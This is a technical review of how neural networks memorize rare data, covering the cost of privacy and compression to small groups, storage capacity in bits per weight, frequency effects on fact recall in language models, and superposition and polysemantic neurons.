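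These scores show that language models memorize rare documents, but not that memorizing them improves accuracy. The models went through their data 60 times, and their accuracy on new text began to fall after about five passes. Developers usually train large language models for far fewer passes. Nobody seems to have repeated the removal test on a large language model, which would require training many copies of it. The claim that such models need to memorize rare text therefore rests mostly on theory and on results from much smaller models.

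### Differential privacy and small groups

The long-tail theory predicts that limits on memorization cost small groups most, and differential privacy is one such limit. A training procedure is differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ in one example and any set of possible trained models,

Pr[the first dataset gives a model in the set] ≤ e^ε × Pr[the second dataset gives a model in the set] + δ

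Here δ is tiny, often one in a million, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. Suppose a network would label a photograph correctly 10 percent of the time without training on it. With ε = 1, training on the photograph can raise this to at most about 27 percent.

Private training clips each example's gradient (the weight change that would reduce the loss on that example) to a fixed maximum length, which limits the example's influence. It then adds noise to the sum of the clipped gradients.

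Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, tested differentially private training on MNIST after cutting the number of 8s from 5,851 to 500. An ordinary network correctly classified 99 percent of 2s and 97 percent of 8s. The private network correctly classified 98 percent of 2s but only 77 percent of 8s.

Clipping shortens the gradients of the rare 8s more than those of other digits, because they are longer. Early in ordinary training, the average gradient had a length of 12 for the 8s and less than 3 for the other digits. Noise also affects the 8s more, because a batch of 256 images contains only two or three of them. With clipping alone, accuracy on 8s was 93 percent, so most of the accuracy loss appeared only when noise was added as well.

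The clipping and noise themselves caused the damage, and the formal privacy guarantee had little to do with it. The network had an ε of 6.23, so e^ε was about 500, and a bound that loose permits almost complete memorization of a label.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found similar gaps for darker-skinned faces and for tweets in African-American English, both of which were rare in their training data. But in their test on wildlife photographs, the private network did well on reptiles, a relatively small class. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reports that accuracy fell by 68 points on a rare MNIST digit and by 7 on the others, but also that the group with the fewest examples does not always lose the most. According to the survey *Differential Privacy and Fairness in Decisions and Learning Tasks* (2022), group size may not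 be the main factor. Other properties, such as how close a group's examples lie to the boundary between classes, also affect how much accuracy the group loses.

### Compression

Developers compress networks by pruning, which sets many weights to zero, or by quantization, which stores each weight less precisely. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) pruned half the weights of an ImageNet network, and its accuracy fell by only 0.8 points. But accuracy on 170 of the 1,000 classes changed by significantly more or less than the average, and the losses were more concentrated than the gains. Quantization affected the classes more evenly than heavy pruning did.

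The images whose predicted label changed after pruning were often difficult for people too. Human reviewers judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20 percent of them, compared with 9 percent of other images. Pruning may therefore remove some memorized bad labels.

*Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues, 2020) examines how pruning affects specific groups, using a network that detects blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond men made up 0.85 percent of the training data and blond women 14 percent. After the researchers pruned 95 percent of the weights, the rate at which the network misclassified men as blond rose by about 50 percent, compared with 6 percent for women. They attribute the difference to the small number of blond men.

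Their other figures make that explanation doubtful. The men wrongly called blond have other hair colours, and such men are common in the data. The share of blond men the network missed rose from 63 to 68 percent, while for blond women it rose from 19 to 27 percent. Total errors increased by about a quarter for both sexes. The network already missed most blond men before pruning, so its accuracy on them had less room to fall.

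Heavier pruning has a clearer effect. *Compress and Compare* (2024) repeated the test with 99 percent of the weights removed and found 146 percent more errors for men and 65 percent more for women. *Bias in pruned vision models* (2023) likewise reports that some networks show no substantial increase in bias with more than 90 percent of their weights removed, but that bias grows with further pruning.

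Compressing a language model can instead remove a larger share of its accuracy on well-known subjects than on obscure ones. In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) applied 11 compression methods to three models with 8 to 9 billion weights and tested them on both kinds of subject. The compressed models usually showed this pattern on one set of questions. After one mild form of pruning, for example, they lost 19 percent of the answers they had previously got right about obscure subjects and 38 to 40 percent of those about better-known subjects. The pattern was less consistent on a second set of questions.

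The models still answered more questions correctly about well-known subjects. They had known fewer of the obscure facts to begin with, and some of their correct answers may have been educated guesses rather than memorized facts. An obscure subject may also appear in many training documents, so these results do not show how compression affects something a model saw only once.

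## How much can a network store, and which facts get the space?

Morris and colleagues found that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per weight, which is the best-known estimate of storage capacity. Other measurements range from about half a bit to 4 bits. Even 4 bits per weight is far too little to store a modern training corpus word for word, so a model can keep only part of it.

### Filling a network with random strings

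Morris and colleagues used random strings of 64 tokens, with each token drawn from 2,048 possibilities. Each token carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, so a string carries 704 bits.

A model can store a small set of strings completely, so at first each added string increases the stored information by its full 704 bits. The total for a model with 6.86 million weights levelled off at about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 strings.

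This plateau is a lower limit on what the weights could hold, because gradient descent may not find the most compact way to store the strings. When Morris and colleagues increased the precision of each weight from 16 bits to 32, the average capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

Ordinary text gives a different curve, because a model can also compress it by learning general patterns. On web text without duplicates, the number of memorized bits rose with dataset size until the data exceeded the model's capacity, then fell. The loss on new text began to improve at about the same point. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model without room for every passage has to share information between passages, and that this sharing produces generalization.

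Part of the fall comes from comparing the model with a larger reference model. A small model trained on a lot of text predicts most passages worse than the reference does, so a passage can go uncounted even if the small model still stores specific information about it.

### Why the measurements disagree

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured the storage of facts instead of strings. They invented people and gave each one a random birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer, about 47 bits per person in total. They trained models on sentences that stated these facts in varying wording and order. The models stored about 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, and about 1 bit per weight when it appeared 100 times.

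Four studies from 2026 add figures. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to give random labels to four-token inputs. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues looked for the smallest network that could memorize every fact in a random list. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy used random strings of 100 binary digits, some far more frequent than others. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng repeated the 704-bit test on LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that developers train while the original model stays frozen.

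| Source | What the network stored | Bits per trained weight |
|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues, whole network | Random strings | 3.95 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings | 3.5 to 3.8 |
| Tan and colleagues, adapters on a small model | Random strings | 2.0 to 3.4 |
| Basareh and colleagues, larger lists | Facts of three tokens each | 2.0 to 2.2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts in varied sentences | 1 to 2 |
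| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | One random label per input | 0.785 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Random binary strings of unequal frequency | 0.5 to 1 |

Training length explains some of the spread. Tan and colleagues' figures were 14 to 34 percent lower when they stopped after 16,000 steps than after 256,000. The last part of a network's capacity takes especially long to fill. According to a formula that *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* fits to its results, a network needs about 37 passes through the data to memorize labels that take up a tenth of its capacity, but about 3,100 for labels that take up half.

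The studies also count different things. The label study counts only the label, although the network must also use weights to tell the inputs apart. When a network stores whole strings, every token counts. This can't be the whole explanation, because Basareh and colleagues also counted only the answer to each query and still found about 2 bits.

Their study shows that the number of bits stored per weight depends heavily on which weights one counts. They report that the number of facts a network can memorize grows exponentially with its width, the number of dimensions in its activations. For their longest list, of 49,920 facts, a width of about 19 was enough. The layers of such a network have only 4,617 weights, so counting the layers alone would give about 150 bits per weight. But the network also has some 316,000 weights in a table with a separate row of numbers for each person or thing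 in the list. Counting all the weights gives 2.2 bits per weight. The exponential growth is real, but it describes only the layers, which are a small part of the network, while the table grows in step with the list.

How much a weight stores also depends on where it is in the network. Adapters of nearly equal size stored 3.06 bits per weight in the feedforward layers, which process each token's activations separately, and 2.03 in the attention layers, which move information between tokens. Tan and colleagues also attached an adapter to a frozen network with random weights, where it stored only 0.71 bits per weight. That network could not give any token a probability above about 2 percent, whatever the adapter did. When the researchers added one trainable number that multiplied all the output scores, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per weight. A low measurement can therefore result from a limit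 on the network's output rather than a lack of capacity in the weights.

Nobody has varied all these conditions in one experiment, so we can't say how much each contributes. For long training on random strings, the figure of 3.6 bits is well supported, because Tan and colleagues came close to it with a different training procedure. For facts that a model can use to answer questions, 2 bits is the better estimate.

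### The average and the exceptions

At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with a billion weights can hold 3.6 billion bits, or 450 megabytes. That is 0.0036 bits for each token in a corpus of a trillion tokens. Suppose storing text word for word takes 3 bits per token on top of the model's general knowledge of language. The model could then hold 1.2 billion tokens, or 0.12 percent of the corpus, and only if it stored nothing else.

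Many models have even less capacity per token. Morris and colleagues cite a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens, for which the same calculation gives 0.0019 bits per token. These figures are extrapolated from a random-string test whose largest models had only about 20 million weights. But even if capacity were ten times as high, these models could store only a small part of their training data verbatim.

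The low average does not prevent a model from memorizing a particular text. On the same assumptions, a novel of 100,000 tokens takes up 300,000 bits, and a model with 70 billion weights has room for about 840,000 such novels. Llama 3.1 70B therefore needs only a tiny part of its capacity to reproduce a Harry Potter book.

When Morris and colleagues trained models on large text datasets with no duplicates, the models completed passages from their training data almost exactly as often as passages they had never seen.

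### Frequent facts first

A fact takes the same number of bits to store however often it appears, but storing it lowers the loss every time it appears. A network with limited capacity can therefore lower its loss most by storing the most frequent facts and leaving out the rest. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) attributes this explanation to earlier work that treats training as compression.

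If the frequencies of a million equal-sized facts follow a Zipf distribution, a network with room for the 100,000 most common ones covers 84 percent of the occasions on which a fact comes up. Doubling the room adds about 5 percentage points, and doubling it again adds another 5. If networks store the most common facts first, performance should rise by a roughly constant amount each time they double in size, until few facts are left to store.

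Nguyen and colleagues tested the order in which networks memorize strings by training them on 100,000 random strings with Zipf-distributed frequencies. Over a full run of their deeper networks, the most common string appeared about 4.2 million times and the rarest about 42 times. The networks memorized the strings roughly from most common to rarest, and a network with twice as many weights got about twice as far down the list. Because the strings had no content, the order can't be due to common strings being easier or more useful.

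The rest of the training data also affects how much a network stores. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed their biographies with junk text, at seven junk tokens for each useful one. With 100 appearances per fact, the models stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. Even with 1,000 appearances per fact, models trained with junk stored slightly less than models trained on clean data with 100. Putting a special marker in front of the useful text reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The marker evidently helped the models store useful text over junk, so frequency is not the only thing that determines whether a fact is stored.

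### Recall in large models

For commercial models, outsiders usually know neither the training data nor how often a fact appears in it. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, used scholarly publications as a substitute. They asked models for ten references on each of 24 topics and checked automatically whether the references existed, had the right details and were relevant. Their measure of how common a topic is in training data was the number of works about it in a public index. For 16 models with between 1 and 405 billion weights, they fitted this formula:

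quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here P is the number of weights in billions, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) keeps the result between 0 and 1. For climate change, with about 1.2 million works, the formula gives 0.26 for a model with 8 billion weights and 0.81 for one with 405 billion. For school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32 works, it gives 0.04 and 0.35 for the same two models. Doubling the number of weights makes up for a topic being about nine times rarer.

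Size and topic together explain 60 percent of the variation. Models with the same number of weights but different training differed by up to 0.23, so the formula predicts individual models only roughly. Models at the bottom of the range mostly produce imitations of references. Eight of the nine political science references from Llama 3.2 1B were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years.

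The number of works on a topic is also an ambiguous measure, because a large topic may come up more often in training but also gives a model more famous papers to choose from. A second result from Smith and colleagues partly avoids this problem. Among references that models recalled correctly, the median paper had 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. The larger model typically recalled less-cited papers, as one would expect if citations reflect how often a paper appears in the training data.

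In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested OLMo-7B on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. The model's training data is public, so they could count the documents that mention both parts of a fact, such as France and Paris. The correlation between the logarithm of this count and the probability of recall was 0.93.

Predicting whether the model will recall one fact is much harder. For each language, Liu and colleagues looked for the document count that best separated recalled facts from the others. This cutoff was 108 documents for English, 12 for Spanish and 3,485 for Arabic. The English cutoff classified 82 percent of the facts correctly, but always predicting success would do almost as well, because the model answers about 80 percent of the English questions correctly. In Arabic, the model recalled 209 facts below the cutoff. Liu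 and colleagues attribute most such cases to transfer from English, where the same facts are common.

### Estimating a model's size from obscure facts

If a model's recall of facts depends on its size, recall can also be used to estimate size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) does this with 1,400 factual questions for models whose developers keep their size secret. The questions fall into seven levels of obscurity. The hardest include naming the research field of computer scientists whose work has only 10 to 50 citations, and even a model with 1.6 trillion weights could not answer these reliably. Across 93 open models, accuracy rose nearly linearly with the logarithm of size, which explained 91 percent of the variation in accuracy. The size estimates are rough, with a 90 percent range that runs from about a third of the estimate to three times the estimate.

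The selection of questions probably makes the relationship look stronger than it is. Li tested the questions on a few reference models of increasing ability and dropped any question that a weaker model got right and a stronger one got wrong. The remaining questions will tend to favour larger models.

Other results from the study are harder to explain in this way. Among 100 open models with known release dates, newer models were not clearly better on obscure facts than older ones of the same size, although small models have become much better at reasoning. This would be expected if better training can teach more efficient procedures but cannot reduce the space needed to store an arbitrary date or name.

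In mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights on each token, the total number of weights predicted factual accuracy better than the number in use. Allen-Zhu and Li found something similar in controlled experiments. Their model with 32 experts used only 8.8 percent of its weights at a time, yet an ordinary model with the same total stored only 1.3 times as much. Evidently, facts can be stored in weights that most inputs don't use.

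All these tests measure what a model answers, which may be less than it has stored. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia point out in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) that later training can make a model avoid obscure questions. Common sampling methods also discard improbable tokens, which may include the right answer about a rare subject.

### Is there a minimum number of appearances?

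The cutoffs for OLMo-7B came from facts that differ in many ways besides frequency. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) controlled frequency by inserting invented facts into the training text of models with 360 million weights. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of times a fact appeared, quickly up to about 300 appearances and then more slowly until it levelled off near 1,000. The curve shows no sharp minimum number of appearances for learning a fact.

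When facts compete with other material, a network may learn them only above some minimum frequency. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* describes work from 2025 that mixed random facts with a more complex source of data. Changing the proportions could abruptly change how much the model learned. The explanation is again how much each bit of storage lowers the loss. When facts are too rare, a network lowers its loss more by using its limited capacity for the other source. If all the facts are equally rare, they all become worth storing at about the same point. The minimum would then depend on the network's size and the rest of the data, so a threshold from one training run may not apply to another.

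The number of appearances a network needs to memorize a string also changes during training. In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, a string 100 times rarer than another needed only about a twenty-fifth as many appearances, because the networks reached it later and had become better at memorizing by then. To check this, the researchers replaced all the strings with new ones halfway through training. The networks memorized the new set much faster than the first, and the largest one-layer network learned some new strings from a single appearance.

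These strings all had the same length and form, which may have made the skill easier to reuse than it would be with ordinary text. But timing may also matter for real facts. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked a model with a billion weights through training and found that the model recalled frequent facts better, but that frequency alone did not determine which facts it learned or forgot. The paper gives when a fact first appears as one possible reason.

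A fact can also lose the space it has gained. In the replacement experiment, the networks could no longer recall the first set of strings by the end of training on the second.

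## When does a rare feature get a direction of its own?

A network's activations, like its weights, have limited capacity. In simple networks that researchers can analyse completely, a feature gets its own dimension only if it matters much more than the features competing with it. Rare features usually share dimensions because they seldom appear together, and so seldom interfere with each other. Researchers disagree about whether unrelated features also share dimensions in large language models.

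### Many features in few dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a network small enough to show what happens when features outnumber dimensions. Its input x is a list of numbers, one per feature, most of them zero. The network multiplies this list by a table of weights W to get a much shorter list, h = Wx, and then tries to recover the original:

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

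Each column of W is the direction of one feature. Multiplying by Wᵀ measures how far h lies along each of these directions. b adds an adjustable constant for each feature, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The loss is the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on the more important features.

In one experiment, a network had to compress five features of different importance into two dimensions. When the features were present on nearly every input, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and ignored the other three. When each feature was absent from 80 percent of inputs, the network stored the four most important as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five in directions that formed a pentagon.

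The pairs work because of the ReLU. If feature A is present alone with a strength of 0.6, the reading is 0.6 along A's direction and −0.6 along B's. The ReLU turns the −0.6 into zero, so both outputs are correct. If A is present at 0.6 and B at 0.4, they partly cancel, and the outputs are 0.2 for A and zero for B. In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature with a strength of 1 also gives each neighbour a false reading of 0.31. A negative b can remove these false readings, but it also lowers the reading of the feature that is present.

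Whether sharing is worthwhile depends on how often the features appear. Take one dimension and two equally important features, with strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1. The network can store one of them perfectly and always output the average for the other. Or it can store both in opposite directions and make errors when they coincide. The expected squared errors are:

| Share of inputs on which each feature is present | Error if the network stores only one | Error if the two share |
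|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 10% | 0.031 | 0.0033 |
| 1% | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

If features couldn't share a direction, the network should drop the rarest ones first, as with rare facts when storage is short. But when both features become ten times rarer, the benefit of storing the second falls about tenfold, while the harm from collisions falls a hundredfold. In this example, sharing is better when each feature is present on fewer than about 57 percent of inputs.

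If only one of the two features is very rare, the fraction of the benefit of storing it that is lost to collisions depends on how often the other appears. Suppose the more common feature is present on 10 percent of inputs. It will then be present on one in ten of the inputs that contain the rare one, so collisions cancel about a tenth of the benefit of storing the rare feature, however rare it is. If the more common feature were present on every input, collisions would cancel all of the benefit. A rare feature therefore shares best with other features that are also usually absent.

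With more dimensions, features can point in directions nearly at right angles to one another instead of in opposite directions. The number of such directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and interference stays small as long as few features are active at once. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

### Ignored, shared or dedicated

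Feature capacity has an exact formula. If Wᵢ is the direction of feature i, including its length, then

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

The sum runs over all features, including i itself. If every other direction is at right angles to Wᵢ, the other terms are zero and Cᵢ is 1. In an opposite pair of equal length, each feature has a capacity of 1/2, and in a regular pentagon, each has 2/5. The capacities cannot add up to more than the number of dimensions.

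Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, work out how a network should divide this total among features to minimize the loss. At the optimum, slightly more capacity would reduce the loss at the same rate for every feature that shares dimensions, because otherwise moving capacity from one to another would lower the loss. A feature gets a dimension of its own if extra capacity would reduce the loss faster than this common rate even when the feature already has a full dimension. A feature gets no capacity if even the first small amount would reduce the loss more slowly than the common rate.

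To put numbers on this, they use a network that has to compute

y = v₁x₁² + v₂x₂² + v₃x₃² + …

with fewer neurons than there are features. Each neuron squares a weighted sum of the features, and the network adds up the results. The value of feature i is the coefficient vᵢ, so it measures how strongly the feature affects the correct answer and not how often the feature appears. The model rescales all features to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

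Frequency comes in through the kurtosis, k = E[x⁴]. Kurtosis is high when a quantity is usually zero and occasionally large. For a feature that is present on a fraction p of inputs, with strengths spread evenly around zero, it is 1.8/p. A kurtosis of 9 therefore corresponds to a feature that is present on one input in five. The expected loss is

(k − 1) Σ (nᵢ − vᵢ)² + 2 Σ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where nᵢ is the squared length of Wᵢ and the second sum runs over all pairs of different features. The first part is the error in each feature's own effect. The second part is interference: if two directions overlap, squaring their weighted sum produces a term in xᵢxⱼ, which the correct answer doesn't contain. As kurtosis rises, the first part counts for more, and it becomes worth accepting some interference to represent more features.

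For k above 3, the best allocation is

Cᵢ = [(k − 1)/(k − 3)] × (vᵢ/λ) − 2/(k − 3)

with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 counted as 1. The number λ works like a price, which rises until the capacities add up to the number of dimensions.

Suppose there is one dimension and two features with values of 1 and 0.5, and the kurtosis is 9. The formula gives 1.333/λ − 0.333 for the first feature and 0.667/λ − 0.333 for the second. These add up to 1 when λ is 1.2, so the capacities are about 0.78 and 0.22. The loss is 1.47, compared with 2 if the first feature used the whole dimension.

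The two features share differently if both become more common or more rare:

| Share of inputs on which each feature is present | Kurtosis | Capacity of the feature with value 1 | Capacity of the feature with value 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% or more | 3 or less | 1 | 0 |
| 36% | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 20% | 9 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| 10% | 18 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 1% | 180 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

When kurtosis is below 3, each extra piece of capacity benefits a feature more than the one before, so the more valuable feature gets the whole dimension. The same happens at exactly 3, where each piece adds the same benefit. Above 3, each extra piece adds less, and the second feature gets a share if its value is high enough. As the features become very rare, the ratio of their capacities approaches the ratio of their values.

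A valuable enough feature gets its own dimension at any kurtosis. With 1,001 features in 101 dimensions, for instance, a feature ten times as valuable as each of the others never shares its dimension.

Scherlis and colleagues give all features the same kurtosis, which makes them equally rare. The same derivation works when each feature has its own kurtosis, so it also covers a rare feature competing with a common one. Suppose the first feature is present on 20 percent of inputs and has a value of 1. The second has an equally strong effect when present, but is present on only 2 percent of inputs. After rescaling, the second feature has a value of 0.1 and a kurtosis of 90. It gets a capacity of 0.07, and the first gets 0.93.

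By comparison, a feature with a value of 0.1 that is present on 20 percent of inputs gets no capacity. Making the rare feature ten times rarer reduces its capacity to about 0.008. In this model, a feature's capacity falls roughly in proportion to its frequency, and the features that get no capacity are those that have little effect even when present.

The exact numbers depend on the network. When Scherlis and colleagues trained networks with six features and three neurons, the results broadly matched their formula, and the overall pattern stayed the same with other activation functions. The network from Elhage and colleagues also went from giving each feature a whole dimension or none to having features share dimensions as they became rarer. But with six features in three dimensions, even a feature orders of magnitude more important than any other shared its dimension, which didn't happen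 in the squaring network.

The two networks also arranged their features differently. The network from Elhage and colleagues often formed small groups, such as opposite pairs, whose features interfered only with each other. In such a network, one could choose neurons that each mix only a few features. In the squaring network, all the features that shared capacity formed one large group, so each neuron would unavoidably mix many of them.

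### A training example as a feature

These calculations assume unlimited data, in which even a very rare feature eventually appears often enough for the network to learn it. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained the network from *Toy Models of Superposition* on limited datasets. Each example contained about ten of 10,000 possible features, so two examples shared a feature only about 1 percent of the time. The researchers scaled every example to the same length and gave the network just two dimensions.

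On small datasets, the directions of the 10,000 features looked disordered, but the network placed the training examples in a regular polygon, with one at each corner. It was representing whole examples instead of the features that made them up. The capacity formula also applies to examples, so when 20 of them share two dimensions, each has a capacity of 2/20, or 0.1.

A training example is an extreme case of a rare feature, since it occurs in only one input in the dataset. Because no two examples appear at the same time, a network with precise enough arithmetic could in principle fit any number of them into two dimensions. In practice, 100 examples spaced evenly around a circle are only 3.6 degrees apart, so the network has to distinguish a reading of 1 from one of 0.998.

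Henighan and colleagues suggest that language models might memorize text in a similar way. Using a separate neuron for each memorized passage would waste many neurons. Because the passages never occur at the same time, they are ideal candidates for superposition. The experiment doesn't test this idea on text.

With thousands of examples, the polygon disappeared and the network represented five general features as a pentagon. It largely ignored the other 9,995, although all 10,000 were equally frequent and important. Five features make up about 0.05 percent of the average input, so these networks had learned little that was general. At dataset sizes between the two regimes, the loss on new data rose before it fell, a pattern called double descent.

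Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher whose comments appear with the paper, investigated what determines when the switch to general features happens. Changing the amount of weight decay did not move the switch, which suggests that the cause is not weight decay keeping the weights too small to hold more examples. Another possibility was that a feature has to appear in several different combinations before the network can distinguish it from the features around it. When Jermyn varied how rare the features were, the switch came when each had appeared about ten times, though the pattern was less clean in networks with more dimensions.

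A feature that appears in only one example is hard to separate from the rest of that example. Zhou and colleagues' linear model could isolate a rare feature by subtracting the features around it, because those were common. Here all the features were equally rare, so on a small dataset the network had no known features to subtract.

Jermyn also repeated one example within a dataset. Two or three copies made no difference, but more copies led the network to store a mixture of examples and general features. In a dataset of 30,000, an example that appeared five times took one corner of the pentagon and displaced a general feature.

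Storing an example lets the network reconstruct all of it, whereas a general feature accounts for only about a tenth of each example that contains it. By this rough count, storing an example that appears five times reduces the loss by 5 units, while representing a typical general feature reduces it by about 3, even though the feature appears about 30 times in a dataset of that size. That would also explain why two or three copies were not enough.

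### Replications

Jermyn repeated the main experiment and found the same three regimes, but at different dataset sizes:

| | Henighan and colleagues | Jermyn |
|---|---|---|
| Polygon of examples starts to break down | about 700 examples | about 100 examples |
| General features appear | 5,000 examples | 20,000 examples |
| Highest loss on new data in between | about 1.01 | about 5,000 |

A network that output only zeros would have a loss of 1. At their worst, the original networks were barely worse than that, while Jermyn's were thousands of times worse. Neither side found the cause of this difference, though Henighan and colleagues suspect the training settings. Each feature appears in one example in 1,000, so the two switches correspond to about 5 and about 20 appearances, and the figure of ten is best read as an order of magnitude.

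Marius Hobbhahn used a tenth as many features and made each one ten times more common. Double descent still appeared, with very similar arrangements of features and examples. Hobbhahn also found it with other loss functions and with a ReLU between the layers. There is therefore good evidence that the switch happens in small networks, but not for exactly where it happens.

### Features that go together, and features left out

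The toy models treat features as independent, so any overlap between their directions only adds error. Real features often occur together. A text that mentions "January" is more likely than usual to mention "February", so a network that slightly activates one feature whenever the other is present will often be right.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) studies an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and then reconstruct its input, which here was a record of the words that occur in a text. The 522 most frequent words had overlapping directions that reflected which words occur together, so the network could recover them with little filtering. For 4,073 other words, it relied on the ReLU to filter out interference. These counts depend on a cutoff that the researchers chose, but they show that a frequent feature doesn't necessarily get a direction at right angles to the rest.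 A direction that overlaps with those of related words may be more useful.

As the researchers gave the autoencoder more dimensions, the words in some groups also separated sooner than those in others. At one size, the months already had directions at right angles to one another, while the Roman numerals still overlapped in an orderly sequence.

Chance can also decide which features get space. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies the network from Elhage and colleagues with all features equally common and equally important. In narrow networks, some features got directions of substantial length and the rest got directions of almost zero length, although earlier analyses had assumed that every feature gets a direction nearly at right angles to the others. Only wider networks represented all the features. The five features that Henighan and colleagues saw in their pentagon are a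 similar case. So when a small network lacks a feature, we can't conclude that the feature was rarer or less useful than the ones it represents.

Evidence from large language models is less direct. Researchers have used sparse autoencoders to extract millions of feature directions from the models' hidden layers, far more than those layers have dimensions. But the designer of a sparse autoencoder limits how many directions it can produce, so the number alone is not proof that the model uses them.

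### Do neurons mix unrelated concepts?

Superposition became the leading explanation for neurons that respond to unrelated things. Much of the early evidence came from InceptionV1, an image classifier in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. Cammarata, who found that circuit with Chris Olah in 2019, now thinks they misread it. They had assumed that later neurons would recover the car feature from the dog neurons, but none do, and Cammarata knows of no other published circuit that fits the theory. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata also concluded that a neuron that responds to cat faces and car fronts was detecting a V shape found in both.

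Cammarata blames faults in InceptionV1's architecture for its muddled later layers. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 percent were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data.

When a toy model runs out of space, a rare feature either gets no direction or gets one that overlaps with unrelated features. Cammarata trained versions of the image model over a 300-fold range of sizes and found that the small ones merged related concepts instead. For example, a small model might have one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger model had separate neurons for particular cars. If this holds generally, a model without room for a rare kind of car would treat it as a car rather than overlap it with unrelated features.

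Neurons can still end up responding to odd collections of inputs. Cammarata describes one that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step was a small extension of the one before, though the result could look like an arbitrary mixture to someone who saw only the finished neuron. Cammarata calls this recursive generalization and thinks it explains most neurons that still seem to have several functions.

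Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90 percent of neuron poles have one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Another 7 percent or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Newer models and better tools may explain much of the difference, but Cammarata acknowledges that the choice of what counts as one job may also explain much of it.

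Counting poles separately also makes the estimate compatible with some superposition. In the toy network's opposite pairs, each pole of a dimension represents exactly one feature, so both poles would count as perfectly clean in this kind of audit, even though two unrelated features share the dimension and each has a capacity of only one half.

The estimate also depends on how an auditor treats weak activations. A feature that shares many neurons with others may activate each of them only slightly, so a study of only strong activations would miss it. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set the weakest 92.2 percent of the expert neurons' activations in a mixture-of-experts model to zero on each pass, and the loss rose by only 2.9 percent. They also found that most neurons have a single role or one that far outweighs the rest.

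This is good evidence that weak activations do little on ordinary text, but an average can hide large increases in loss on rare inputs. If one kind of input makes up a thousandth of the text and its loss rises tenfold from a typical level, the average loss rises by only 0.9 percent. Tigges and colleagues also acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, meaning they respond to unrelated things. One of their examples is a neuron for Colorado with a second, rare role involving tornadoes.

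The test also left out the shared expert, a block of neurons that is active on every token. inneratom-ai reports that when the shared expert is included, the model keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons under the same rule, instead of 7.8 percent. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sends different tokens to different experts. Neurons looked almost as selective when a simple clustering method sorted the tokens instead. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends less on the token.

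Shone and Dunlap avoid some of these difficulties by looking at how a neuron affects the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John", though it seems to mix unrelated concepts if we look only at its inputs.

A neuron's output provides a more direct test of harmful sharing. A neuron always adds the same list of numbers to the activations that later layers read, scaled by how active the neuron is. If one pole served two unrelated concepts that needed different outputs, the neuron would add both outputs whenever either concept was present. This seldom happens, as the figure of about 1 percent in their samples indicates. They also found that changing a fact usually requires changing many neurons, but these neurons generally represent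 concepts related to the fact. A fact can therefore be spread over many neurons without being mixed with unrelated material.

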